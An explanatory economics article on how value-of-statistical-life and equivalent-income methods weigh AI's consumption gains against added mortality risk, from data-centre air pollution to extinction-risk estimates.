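# Weighing higher output against added risk of death from AI: methods and their limits

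## What is being traded, and how is a risk of death priced?

Welfare economics is the study of whether a change leaves people better or worse off. One long-standing problem is how to judge changes that make people richer but also make some of them more likely to die, as roads, pesticides and coal plants do. Artificial intelligence raises this problem over an unusually wide range of scales. The power plants that supply data centres can add fine particles to the air nearby, and some researchers think advanced AI systems could kill everyone.

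Suppose a new AI system raises everyone's consumption by a tenth but also raises the death rate. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, rises with consumption, and the deaths reduce it only by what the dead would have produced. The deaths can even raise GDP per person if those who died produced less than average. To judge the deployment as a whole, we need to express the deaths in the same units as the consumption. The standard way is to look at what people give up to make their own lives a little safer.

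The added risk can be small and spread over many people, as it is with fatal accidents at work and most pollution. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, put the average risk of a fatal accident at work in US private industry at about 1 in 25,000 a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rules typically cut a person's yearly risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000, according to its guidance page *Mortality Risk Valuation*.

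A pandemic is a much larger risk, and a whole population shares it at once. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States, a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and people cut back their activity so sharply that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Jones (2025) uses that episode as a benchmark for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* A virus designed with the help of AI would also pose this kind of risk.

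Extinction leaves nobody to enjoy the extra output. Its probability can't be estimated from past cases, because there are none, so the available estimates are opinions. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

From one person's point of view these risks differ only in size. A 1% chance of dying is the same 1% whether one person in a hundred will die or everyone will die with a probability of 1%, and the standard method gives both the same price. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, adopts that convention while remarking that many people's instinct goes against it. (Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at the AI company Anthropic, as the newsletter Platypus Economics discloses; both papers predate the move.)

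### Utility, and why death sits at zero

Economists write u(c) for the utility of consuming an amount c, meaning how good that consumption is for the person. When the outcome is uncertain, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results to get expected utility. Under expected utility theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected utility.

An extra $1,000 does more for someone living on $10,000 a year than for someone living on $100,000. In the jargon, marginal utility, the utility of one more dollar, falls as consumption rises. The utility function that most of the work on AI and mortality uses builds this in with a single number, γ (some papers write θ). It has "constant relative risk aversion", or CRRA for short:

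u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)  if γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c  if γ = 1

Marginal utility is then c^(−γ). Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of their next dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2 or an eighth if γ is 3. The size of γ is disputed.

The constant ū sets the level of utility relative to death. A utility scale has no natural zero, so modellers by convention assign zero to being dead, which means a life better than death must have positive utility. When γ is above 1, the consumption term in the formula is negative at every level of consumption, so without a positive ū the model would imply that everyone is better off dead. Jones points out that ū is then also a ceiling, because utility cannot rise above it however much people consume. Economists call such a utility function bounded.

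Modellers cannot observe ū directly, so they choose a value that makes the person in the model pay as much for safety as real people do. This requires a measured price of risk.

### From expected utility to a price

The older way of valuing a life, the human capital approach, was to add up the person's expected future earnings. Andersson and Treich (2009), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, give two reasons why economists abandoned it. It values a retired person's life at nothing, and it does not measure how much people care about staying alive. The alternative starts from what people will pay to lower their own risk of death. Jacques Drèze published it in French in 1962, and it became widely known after a 1968 essay by Thomas Schelling. Michael Jones-Lee developed the theory further in the 1970s.

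Take a person with wealth w who survives the coming year with probability p. If they live, their utility is u(w). If they die, it is b(w), which stands for whatever value they place on leaving the money to others. Their expected utility is

V = p·u(w) + (1−p)·b(w).

Now raise the chance of survival by a very small amount dp and take away just enough money to leave V where it was. The extra safety adds (u(w) − b(w))·dp to expected utility. Each dollar taken away subtracts its marginal utility, which is u′(w) if the person lives and b′(w) if they die, so on average p·u′(w) + (1−p)·b′(w). Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the number of dollars the person would give up per unit of survival probability:

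VSL = (u(w) − b(w)) / (p·u′(w) + (1−p)·b′(w)).

This fraction is the value of a statistical life, or VSL. The top is the utility lost by dying, and the bottom is the expected marginal utility of money. The VSL is a person's marginal rate of substitution between wealth and survival, which is the rate at which they would give up wealth for a very small increase in their chance of surviving.

The formula implies that richer people have a higher VSL, because they have more to lose and a dollar means less to them. It also implies a higher VSL for people already in great danger, because they will probably not live to spend the money they give up. Andersson and Treich call this the dead-anyway effect. In a simple version of their model that places no value on bequests, halving the chance of survival, p, doubles the VSL. For ordinary yearly risks, p is so close to 1 that the effect hardly matters,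 and if bequests have no value, the formula reduces to approximately u(w)/u′(w).

If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Their value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore $10 million.

Such a figure is useful because it can be applied to decisions where nobody has asked the people affected what they would pay. Andersson and Treich imagine a city of 100,000 identical residents in which a road scheme would cut expected deaths from five a year to two. If each resident would pay $150 a year for the scheme, the city values three statistical lives at $15 million, or $5 million each. A planner who already knew the $5 million figure from another choice the residents had made could value the scheme without a survey. In a real example, Platypus Economics estimates that airbags cost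 US car buyers about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life, far below a VSL of $10 million.

Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to avoid a risk, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to bear it. For small risks, the two are nearly equal and grow in proportion to the risk, so one price can represent both. Neither condition holds for large risks. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would not necessarily accept certain death for $10 million, and most people could not raise $10 million to avoid it. The EPA has worried that the term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) suggests otherwise, and proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk", measured in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of dying, so that a VSL of $10 million would be stated as $10.

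### Where the numbers come from

Most estimates come from the labour market. Employers have to pay more for dangerous jobs than for safe ones to attract the same kind of worker. To estimate this premium, researchers match workers to the death rate in their industry and occupation, then regress wages on that rate, holding constant such things as schooling, age and experience. If a worker on $50,000 a year earns 2% more for each additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the premium is $1,000 and the implied VSL is again $10 million.

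*Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) estimates how much more workers in Taiwan earned for riskier jobs, using data on more than 10,000 workers a year from 1982 to 1997. Wages were roughly 1% to 7% higher for each additional 1-in-10,000 risk of a fatal accident, depending on the year. The estimated value of a statistical life (VSL) rose from under $1 million to about $6 million (in 1991 dollars) as Taiwan grew richer. In the United States, a VSL of $10 million would mean the average private-sector worker earns about $400 more a year for bearing the average risk of a fatal accident.

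Other researchers look at what people pay for safer cars, or ask people in surveys how much they would pay for a given reduction in risk. One team used the effect of airbags on car prices to estimate the value of a statistical life at $10.5 million. Another estimated it at only $1.54 million from states' choices of speed limits, which trade travel time against deaths.

That spread is typical. Kniesner and Viscusi reproduce a compilation of 1,025 estimates with a median of $9.7 million. One in twenty is above $35 million, and one in twenty is below minus $1.7 million. A negative value would mean that workers in more dangerous jobs earned less, other things equal. Among the best estimates from 68 studies, the median is $10.1 million and the middle 90% run from $1.2 million to $26 million. The median is fairly stable across the two sets, although individual studies differ widely.

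US agencies still have to choose a figure. For 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services uses $14.1 million, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025* (Kearsley 2025) gave $13.6 million in 2024 dollars. The Department of Transportation uses very similar values. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date, lists $13.7 million for 2024 and $14.2 million for 2025.

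The agreement between the two departments offers limited reassurance, because both began with about $9 million in 2012 or 2013 and have since adjusted that figure for inflation and rising incomes. The EPA's default is older, at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. Analysts update it to the year of their analysis and apply it to everyone regardless of age or income. According to *Revisiting the Environmental Protection Agency’s Value of a Statistical Life* (2023), it rests on 17 wage studies and five surveys from between 1974 and 1991. In January 2026 the agency said it would stop putting dollar values on certain health effects of fine particles and ozone, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026).

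Payson, Dwyer and Payson reject the wage method in a 2026 discussion paper, *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life*. They argue that workers cannot price a risk they do not know about. They reason that regulators would not need to hire epidemiologists and engineers to identify these dangers if workers already knew them well enough to bargain over them.

Kniesner and Viscusi make the usual argument that wages can reflect a job's risk even if some workers don't know it, because the wage depends mainly on the marginal worker, the one who is only just willing to take the job. Where researchers have asked workers about danger, the answers track the real accident rates. In one sample of chemical workers, the average belief matched the recorded injury rate for the industry. Hammitt and colleagues tested whether it matters if workers cannot foresee next year's risk. They replaced the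 actual death rates with forecasts from the previous two years, and the estimates barely changed.

This reply holds for accidents but is weaker for disease, because the death rates in wage studies generally cover injuries such as falls and crashes, while epidemiologists were most needed for illness from long exposure. Using the resulting VSL for air pollution therefore assumes that people would pay as much to avoid a slow, invisible risk as to avoid a sudden, familiar one. That assumption is even harder to justify for a risk from AI that nobody has yet experienced.

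Payson and colleagues also argue that wage gaps understate the pay that workers require. If employers cut jobs when dangerous work becomes expensive, wages need not rise by the full amount workers would want for the danger. In the standard model, the gap still matches what the marginal worker requires, since anyone who could gain by switching jobs would switch. But workers who avoided the dangerous jobs would have wanted more, so a VSL from wages may well be too low for the population as a whole. Correcting for that would raise the monetary value assigned to every added risk of death.

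### A year of life, measured in years of consumption

A VSL is a price for all of a person's remaining years, whereas a gain in consumption arrives year by year. To compare the two, Jones divides the VSL by the years a person has left. A typical American of 40 has about 40 years left, so a VSL of $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life. Jones uses $40,000 for annual consumption per person, which makes a year of life worth about six years' consumption.

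In the notation of the model, this ratio is the value of a life-year:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c).

The ratio of the value of a year of life to that year's consumption is the simplified VSL formula above, u/u′, for a single year, divided by consumption in that year. If every dollar of consumption were as valuable as the last one, and there were no constant ū, the ratio would be 1 and a year of life would be worth what the person spends in it. The ratio is higher because the denominator counts every dollar at the low value of the last one, while the numerator includes the much higher value of the first dollars, which pay for food and shelter.

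The measured value of 6 is what pins down ū. With CRRA utility,

v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)  if γ is not 1

v(c) = ū + log c  if γ = 1.

If today's consumption is set to 1, ū must be 6 when γ is 1 and 7 when γ is 2. The value of a life-year today is then 6 in both versions, but the values diverge as people get richer. If everyone's consumption doubles, the value of a life-year rises to 6.7 in the first version and 13 in the second.

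The figure of 6 is less firm than its frequent use suggests. In the 2025 paper, Jones keeps the VSL of $10 million but uses the 2023 figure of $56,000 for consumption per person. The remaining life of an average American is then worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption for each of the 40 remaining years. The same risk of death therefore carries less weight relative to consumption than in the earlier paper, only because the consumption figure changed.

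Discounting, by contrast, raises the ratio. The Department of Health and Human Services puts remaining life expectancy at age 40 at 40.7 years, but it counts later years for less than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 40.7 years become 23.1. Kearsley divides $14.1 million by 23.1 to get $611,000 per year of life, about 11 times consumption of $56,000.

### A 10% gain against a one-time risk

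Suppose now that a deployment raises consumption by 10% for good and carries a one-time probability δ of killing the person. Without it, each year of life has utility u(c). With it, the person survives with probability 1−δ and enjoys slightly more than u(c) every year. For small changes, the gain in utility per year is u′(c) times the extra consumption, and the loss is δ times u(c). Dividing both by u′(c)·c gives a rule that fits on one line:

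accept if g > δ·v(c),

where g is the proportional gain in consumption. With v(c) at 6, the gain has to be more than six times the risk. A risk of 1% needs a gain of at least 6%, so the 10% on offer is enough. A risk of 2% needs 12%, and the deployment fails.

In dollars, 10% of $40,000 is $4,000 a year in extra consumption, or $160,000 over 40 years. At a VSL of $10 million, a 1% risk of death costs $100,000 and a 2% risk costs $200,000. The VSL covers all the years a person has left, and the extra consumption arrives over those same years, so the $100,000 should be compared with the $160,000 rather than with one year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

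The numbers come from the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, in which each further year of running an advanced AI adds 10% to consumption and a 1% or 2% chance of extinction. Jones describes the two risk figures as "completely made up". They are useful because one is below the break-even risk and the other is above it, and because experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than a factor of two.

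The line itself moves with the inputs. The risk cut-off, the highest δ at which the deployment still raises expected welfare, is g divided by v(c) under the marginal rule. For a gain of 10% the published figures put it in these places:

| Inputs | Value of a life-year, v(c) | Risk cut-off | 1% risk | 2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 2023: $10 million, 40 years, $40,000 | 6.25 | 1.6% | passes | fails |
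| Jones, 2025: $10 million, 40 years, $56,000 | 4.5 | 2.2% | passes | passes |
| Kearsley, 2026: $14.1 million, 40.7 years, $56,000 | 6.2 | 1.6% | passes | fails |
| Kearsley, 2026, with 3% discounting: 23.1 years | 10.9 | 0.9% | fails | fails |

The last two rows compare a VSL in 2025 dollars with consumption in 2023, which makes the ratios slightly too high. Even so, updating both the VSL and consumption gives almost the same ratio that the 2023 paper started with, so 6 is a reasonable round number without discounting. Discounting lowers the cut-off because extra consumption in distant years counts for less, while the VSL, which researchers measure as a lump sum, does not change. The official range for the VSL matters as much as discounting does. At a 3% discount rate, the department's low and high values put the cut-off at about 2% and 0.6%, respectively.

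All of these calculations use a price for very small risks to value a risk of 1% or 2%, and that price stops being reliable as the risk grows.

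## How does equivalent income put income and length of life on one scale?

The VSL is a price for small changes in risk. Economists who compare two countries, or the same country forty years apart, face much larger differences, such as 20 years of life expectancy. They often use equivalent income, which compares one combination of income and length of life with another.

Take a person who has income y and lives for L years, and pick a reference lifespan L̄, say 80 years. The person's equivalent income ŷ is the income that, together with a life of exactly L̄ years, would be as good for them as what they actually have:

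U(ŷ, L̄) = U(y, L).

Here U is the person's own utility from income and length of life. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, expresses the same idea by defining equivalent income as actual income minus the most the person would pay to move from their actual situation to the reference one. Someone who earns $50,000, lives to 75 and would give up at most $6,000 a year to live to the reference age of 80 has an equivalent income of $44,000.

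Most applied studies assume that lifetime utility is the number of years times the utility of one year's consumption, or L·u(c). The equation then becomes L̄·u(ĉ) = L·u(c), where ĉ is equivalent consumption. Researchers still need a VSL to set the level of u, so all the uncertainty in the VSL carries over. But this method has the advantage of accounting for the curvature of the utility function over a large change, whereas applying a single price treats value as linear.

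### A 10% gain against one year of life

Suppose an AI deployment raises everyone's consumption by 10% for good, while extra pollution and accidents lower life expectancy from 80 years to 79. Set today's consumption at 1 and the reference lifespan at 80. With γ at 2 and a year of life worth six years' consumption, u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Lifetime utility without the deployment is 80 × 6 = 480. With the deployment, the steps are:

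u(1.1) = 7 − 1/1.1 = 6.0909

79 × 6.0909 = 481.18

481.18 / 80 = 6.0148

7 − 1/ĉ = 6.0148, so ĉ = 1/0.9852 = 1.015

Consumption rises by 10%, but equivalent consumption rises by only 1.5% because the lost year of life cancels most of the gain. With log utility, u(c) = 6 + log c, lifetime utility is 79 × 6.0953 = 481.53, and the same steps give a 1.9% rise in equivalent consumption.

The loss of life cancels the gain when life expectancy falls to 480 / 6.0909 = 78.8 years, so the deployment stops being worthwhile once it shortens life expectancy by about 1.2 years (1.25 with log utility).

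The marginal rule, g > δ·v(c), would have given a larger net gain. Losing one year out of 80 is a loss of 1.25% of a life. With v(c) = 6, that is equivalent to losing 7.5% of consumption, so a 10% rise in consumption leaves a net gain of 2.5%. This figure is larger partly because the rule values every extra dollar at today's marginal utility, although the last dollars of a 10% rise are worth less than the first. The rule also values the lost year at the old level of consumption, although the person would have lived it at the new, higher level.

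This utility function works only for incomes fairly close to the American average. With γ at 2, u(c) falls to zero at one seventh of today's consumption. If today's consumption is $40,000, the function rates a life on less than about $5,700 a year as worse than death. Billions of people live on less than that and show no sign of considering their lives worse than death. With log utility, the threshold is about $100.

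### Fifty years of measurements

*Equivalent income versus equivalent lifetime* (Onder, Pestieau and Ponthiere, 2022) traces the method to the economist Dan Usher, who in 1973 added a monetary value for falling death rates to the usual measure of economic growth. By this measure, a country whose people were living longer had grown faster than its national accounts suggested.

Becker, Philipson and Soares (2005), in *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality*, applied the idea to 96 countries between 1960 and 2000. In the half of countries that were poorer in 1960, "full income", which includes the value of longer lives, grew by 4.1% a year, with longer lives contributing 1.7 percentage points. In the richer half it grew by 2.6% a year, with longer lives contributing 0.4 points. Without those contributions, the two groups grew at 2.4% and 2.2%, so nearly all of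 the catching up came from people living longer. A table from the study, reproduced by the population research organisation PRB, values the longevity gain in the poorer half at $1,456 per person, when income per person there had reached $3,092.

In *International Comparisons of Living Standards by Equivalent Incomes*, Fleurbaey and Gaulier (2009) compared 24 rich countries by GDP per person, corrected for working time, the risk of unemployment, healthy life expectancy, household size and inequality. Their ranking differed substantially from the GDP ranking. In an early summary of the work, CEPII (2006), a French research centre, reported that Japan and France moved up and the United States moved down.

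The best-known estimates come from Jones and Klenow's *Beyond GDP?* (2010), which the *American Economic Review* published in revised form in 2016. Jones and Klenow imagine a person who draws a level of consumption, an amount of leisure and a date of death at random from the people who live in a country. They then ask what fraction of American consumption would make this person indifferent between a random life in the United States and a random life in another country, such as France. That fraction is France's consumption-equivalent welfare. French consumption per person in 2005 was 60% of the American level. Lower mortality, lower inequality and more leisure each added roughly ten points, bringing France's welfare to 92% of the American level.

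In the simplest version of their model, which uses log utility, the logarithm of this fraction λ is a sum:

log λ = (e − e_US)/e_US × (utility of a year in the country) + log(c/c_US) + leisure term + inequality term,

where e is life expectancy. The 80-to-79-year example with log utility is the same formula without the last two terms. The lost year contributes −1/80 × 6.095 = −0.076, the extra consumption contributes log 1.1 = 0.095, and the sum is the 0.019 found above.

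Jones and Klenow also find that their measure has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person across countries. Incomes differ so much between the richest and poorest countries that almost any measure of living standards will correlate strongly with them. The measure is still useful because the typical gap between welfare and income was about 35% among the 13 countries with the best data, several times the 10% gain in the AI example.

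### The choice of reference lifespan

The example used 80 years as the reference because that was life expectancy without the deployment. Other choices give different answers to the same question:

| Reference lifespan | Change in equivalent consumption, γ = 2 | Change with log utility |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | does not exist | +2.6% |
| 70 years | +13.4% | +2.2% |
| 80 years | +1.5% | +1.9% |
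| 100 years | +0.5% | +1.5% |

The sign is the same wherever an answer exists, because it depends only on whether the person prefers the new situation to the old one. The size can vary. With γ at 2, utility can never rise above 7, and someone who has 80 years at today's consumption would need seven times that consumption to be equally well off with 70 years. At that level, extra money adds so little utility that matching a small improvement takes a lot more of it. Below about 69 years, no amount of money is enough. Onder and colleagues give a similar example to show that an equivalent income may not exist, even with an ordinary-looking utility function.

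Jones and Klenow faced a version of this problem when comparing poor countries with the United States. Their main measure is how far American consumption would have to fall to make life in the United States as bad as life in the poor country. It multiplies the difference in life expectancy by the utility of a year in the poor country. Since the model gives such a year very little utility, living 50 years instead of 80 lowers measured welfare very little, a result they call extreme. If the measure is instead how much consumption in the poor country would have to rise to match American welfare, the lost years are valued at the high American utility of a year, and the poor country looks much worse off.

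Critics have long called the reference arbitrary, but Fleurbaey replies that it can be justified ethically. He argues that the reference should be a situation in which it would be fair to compare people by income alone, and that for some problems, such as sharing the cost of a public good, a few simple principles of fairness are enough to determine it. He concedes that economists are far from having a complete theory for every case. For a decision about whether to go ahead with a particular deployment, the natural reference is life expectancy without it, because equivalent income then starts out equal to actual income and the change is easy to interpret.

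### Measuring in years instead of money

The same method can also express a person's situation in years instead of income. For a fixed reference income ȳ, a person's equivalent lifetime L̂ is the number of years at that income that would be as good as their actual income y and length of life L: U(ȳ, L̂) = U(y, L).

In the AI example with γ at 2, the reference is today's consumption and L̂ is 481.18/6, or 80.2 years. The deployment is therefore worth about ten extra weeks of life, a gain of 0.25%, compared with 1.5% on the consumption scale. For small changes near the reference point, the two percentages differ by a factor of v(c), which is 6 here, so a percentage change in welfare is ambiguous unless its scale is stated.

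The gap can matter for large changes too. Onder and colleagues measured how much the civil war harmed the average person in Syria. Between 2010 and 2016, income per person fell from $2,806 to $1,215 and life expectancy fell from 74.4 years to 69.5. With the pre-war figures as the reference, equivalent income fell by 59% to 62%, while equivalent lifetime fell by 37% to 52%. The ranges reflect a low and a high VSL, and the higher VSL makes the loss larger in money but smaller in years. This is because people who value life more would give up more income to regain their old chances of survival, and fewer years to regain their old income.

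The two measures agree on which situation is better when everyone has the same preferences, as assumed so far, but they can disagree when preferences differ. Suppose Ana and Ben both live to 80. Ana consumes 1.2 and her utility per year is 6 + log c, while Ben consumes 1.1 and his is 2 + log c, because he cares less about living longer. With a reference lifespan of 80, Ana has the higher equivalent income because she consumes more. With a reference consumption of 1, Ana's equivalent lifetime is 80 × 6.182/6 = 82.4 years and Ben's is 80 × 2.095/2 = 83.8. Ben's is longer because he values each extra year less, so it takes more of them to make up for consuming 1 instead of 1.1.

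Onder and colleagues prove that no measure respecting each person's preferences can always agree with both rankings. One argument for the money scale is that more income is always welcome, whereas more years are a burden to someone in great misery. The argument for the scale in years, which goes back to Amartya Sen, is that a person has to be alive to pursue any goal.

### Whose preferences count?

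Two people with the same income and lifespan can have different equivalent incomes, because one would give up more income to live to the reference age. Fleurbaey considers this a strength. According to the summary of Fleurbaey (2016) in *Equivalent income*, he rejects measures of reported happiness because people get used to bad circumstances and use the answer scales differently. He also rejects fixed lists of what makes a life good, because whoever writes the list chooses the weights. Equivalent income instead uses the trade-offs that people would make themselves.

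One odd consequence is that a person can count as worse off than someone who is poorer and dies younger. Suppose one person has $50,000 and 75 years, and would pay $2,000 a year to reach 80, while another has $52,000 and 76 years, and would pay $10,000 a year. Their equivalent incomes are $48,000 and $42,000. Sen separately objected that two people with the same preferences and circumstances have identical equivalent incomes even if one is ecstatic and the other miserable.

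Equivalent income can also rank someone who finds life not worth living above someone who finds it worth living, a problem that Onder and co-authors identified in 2018. Suppose two people live for the reference lifespan. One earns $20,000 and thinks life is worth living on anything above $10,000. The other earns $30,000 but would need $40,000 to find life worth living. The second person has the higher equivalent income. In *Measuring Well-Being and Lives Worth Living*, Fleurbaey and Ponthiere (2019) propose subtracting each person's threshold from their equivalent income, which gives $10,000 and minus $10,000. They also use one reference lifespan for lives that are worth living and another for lives that are not.

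Few studies face these problems in practice, because data on individual preferences are scarce and most researchers give everyone the same utility function, as Jones and Klenow do. The models of AI and mortality also use a single utility function, so they don't account for the preferences of someone who would refuse the 10% gain to keep the extra year, or of someone who would give up two years for it.

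### What life expectancy leaves out

Life expectancy falls from 80 years to 79 if everyone dies at 79, or if one person in 40 dies at 40 and everyone else lives to 80. Since lifetime utility is years times u(c), equivalent consumption rises by 1.5% in both cases.

Da Costa (2025), in *Beyond GDP and Life Expectancy*, a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, builds a measure that separates the two. It starts from two imaginary societies. In one, everybody lives to 50. In the other, half the people die at 10 and half at 90. Life expectancy is 50 in both, but surveys and experiments find that many people are averse to such inequality. Da Costa replaces the plain average with

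(average of l^(1−a))^(1/(1−a)),

where l is a person's lifespan and a is the degree of aversion to inequality; when a is 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean. For the society where everyone lives to 50, the result is always 50. For the unequal one it is 40 years if a is 0.5, 30 if a is 1, and 22.5 if a is 1.5.

The adjustment can reverse the conclusion about the AI deployment. If one person in 40 dies at 40, the adjusted lifespan with a = 1 is 78.6 years, which is below the break-even point of 78.8, and equivalent consumption falls by 1.4%. With a = 0.5, equivalent consumption rises by 0.2%. Survey estimates of a vary widely, but several are between 1 and 1.6. A planner who accepted those estimates would reject the deployment if the deaths came early, but accept it if everyone instead lost one year at the end of life.

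Da Costa uses the measure to compare the European Union with the United States, taking the lowest death rates in the world at each age as the reference. Average income in the EU was about 0.7 of the American level in 2022, or 0.8 after adjusting for life expectancy. When a is 0.5, accounting for inequality in lifespans hardly changes this ratio, but adding inequality in incomes puts the EU ahead. When a is 1.5 and both kinds of inequality are included, the EU is ahead in every year studied since 2000. These results use a γ of 0.8, which makes a year of life in the EU worth only about three years' income. Da Costa avoids values of γ above 1.1 because they would put too many people below the income at which life is worth living.

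It also matters whether a rise in deaths lasts. Statisticians calculate life expectancy by assuming that one year's death rates will continue forever. Jones and Klenow warn in the 2016 appendix to *Beyond GDP?* that their measure uses a single year's data in much the same way. Da Costa leaves out 2020 because Covid-19 did not permanently raise the death rate. An extra 0.3% risk of death in one year takes about six weeks off the expected life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. If the same extra risk returned every year from birth, it would take about nine years off an 80-year life. An AI-designed virus that strikes once and a lasting rise in air pollution could produce the same death rate in a given year, and life expectancy for that year would be the same in both cases.

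Averages also don't show how gains and losses are distributed. Suppose half the population gets a 20% rise in consumption and loses no years, while the other half gets no rise and loses two years. Average consumption rises by 10% and life expectancy is 79, as in the earlier example. But with γ at 2, equivalent consumption rises by 20% for the first group and falls by 13% for the second. Whether the gain justifies the loss then depends on the weight each group receives. Da Costa assumes that income and lifespan are independent, but acknowledges that poorer people tend to die younger. Accounting for that link would lower measured welfare, because the same people would be badly off in both respects.

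Equivalent income, like the VSL, treats deaths that happen separately the same as deaths that happen all at once. Da Costa's adjustment would too if a planner used it to calculate expected welfare, because it evaluates each person's lifespan on its own and then averages the results.

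## What do the methods say where the deaths can be counted?

Much of the electricity that data centres use comes from power plants that burn coal or gas. These plants release fine particles, known as PM2.5, and gases that form more of these particles in the air. People who breathe the particles for years die earlier on average.

The best-known estimate of deaths from US data centres is 433 for 2023, with a range of 320 to 546. It comes from *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first released as *The Unpaid Toll*.

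### From electricity to deaths

The calculation starts with the 176 terawatt-hours of electricity that US data centres used in 2023. Han and colleagues divide the country into 14 grid regions and work out what share of each region's electricity went to data centres. They then attribute the same share of that region's power-plant emissions to data centres. They also add emissions from the data centres' backup diesel generators, assuming that the generators emit 10% of what their permits allow.

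The next step is exposure. COBRA, a screening model from the EPA, estimates how far the wind carries the pollution and how much it raises the concentration of particles in each county. To turn concentrations into deaths, modellers use long-running studies that compare death rates among people who breathe cleaner and dirtier air. For one county, the usual formula is

added deaths = population × baseline death rate × (1 − e^(−β·ΔPM)),

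where ΔPM is the rise in fine particles, in micrograms per cubic metre, and β is the strength of the response. COBRA uses a low β of 0.0064 and a high one of 0.0113. In a county of a million people where 1% die each year, an extra 0.01 micrograms would cause 0.6 deaths a year with the low value and 1.1 with the high one.

Finally, Han and colleagues multiply the deaths by a VSL and add smaller sums for asthma, heart attacks and other illnesses. The total for 2023 is $6.7 billion, or about $15 million per death. For 2028, they project 705 to 1,262 deaths and a cost of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion, depending on how fast data centres grow.

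The VSL is the same whatever the victim's age, and air pollution is especially dangerous to older people. If a typical victim had ten years left to live, the death would be valued at about $6 million using Kearsley's figure of $611,000 per year of life.

Mytton objects in *Overestimating data center public health costs* that the assumption about generators amounts to running them for 36 days a year, about 30 times normal use. This misreads the assumption, which is that generators emit 10% of what their permits allow, not that they run for 10% of the hours in a year. A long power cut could use up a data centre's annual permit within a few days, according to a Virginia state report that Han and colleagues cite. Virginia's generators emitted about 7% of their permitted amount in 2023. In any case, generators account for only 32 of the 433 deaths.

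A more serious weakness is that COBRA's emissions data reflect the regulations in force in May 2018. Han and colleagues also assign data centres their region's average emissions, but a decision about a new data centre depends on which power plants would generate more to supply it.

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, provides a useful check on Han and colleagues' estimate, although it also relies on regional averages. Muller uses records for about 2,800 individual data centres, mostly 2025 emissions data, and a different air-quality model. Muller estimates the damage from local air pollution in 2025 at $4.6 billion, counting only deaths and using a VSL of $10 million, which implies about 460 deaths. Per unit of electricity, that is about a quarter fewer than Han and colleagues found, which is close agreement for this kind of work.

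Outdoor air pollution kills about 83,000 Americans a year, according to Masley's *A crash course on US air pollution*. By either figure, data centres account for roughly half a percent of those deaths.

### The deaths against the output

Muller compares the damage from AI's electricity use with what AI might add to the economy. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that AI used about 15% of data-centre electricity, and the share has probably grown since. If AI raises US GDP by 0.5%, or roughly $150 billion a year, the damage equals 2.4% of that gain. Most of the damage is to the climate, and deaths from air pollution come to about 0.5% of the gain.

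Attributing the pollution from every data centre to AI, including those that mine cryptocurrency, would raise the monetary value of the deaths to 3% of the gain. The 0.5% boost is an assumption, and part of any rise in GDP pays for chips and buildings that soon wear out. But the deaths would outweigh the gain only if the true gain were less than a thirtieth of the assumed one.

Even when AI's benefits outweigh its harms overall, that doesn't justify every death, because some are cheap to prevent. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the gas turbines in Mississippi, near the Tennessee border, that power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. Two satellites recorded a rise of about half in nitrogen dioxide near the site. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 deaths a year, valued at $49 million. Nearly all the harm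 comes from units without selective catalytic reduction, a standard system that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust.

On new turbines, the system would prevent damage worth 1.5 to 1.6 times its cost over 30 years. But Mississippi authorised the turbines as temporary equipment, and over a single temporary stay the system would cost more than it saves. Even over 30 years, the cost exceeds the benefits if the state counts only deaths within its borders. About 82% of the deaths occur elsewhere, so by simple proportion the benefits to Mississippi would cover less than a third of the cost.

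### Warming as a share of AI's gains

Muller attributes $24.6 billion in total damage to data centres, $20 billion of it from greenhouse gases. That figure covers only the data centres' electricity. AI could also raise emissions by making the whole economy larger. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) include this effect in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, which adds an AI sector to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. They consider two futures. In the first, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did. In the second, it resembles an industrial revolution, and income per person grows by 4.1% a year in 2100 instead of 1.8%. Under current climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in the first future and 0.8°C in the second.

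To compare whole futures, Ye and colleagues use permanent-equivalent variation, which resembles the equivalent consumption of the previous section. They look for the constant percentage cut φ that, applied to consumption in every year of a baseline future, makes it exactly as bad as the future under study:

Σ D_t·L_t·U(C*_t) = Σ D_t·L_t·U((1−φ)·C_t).

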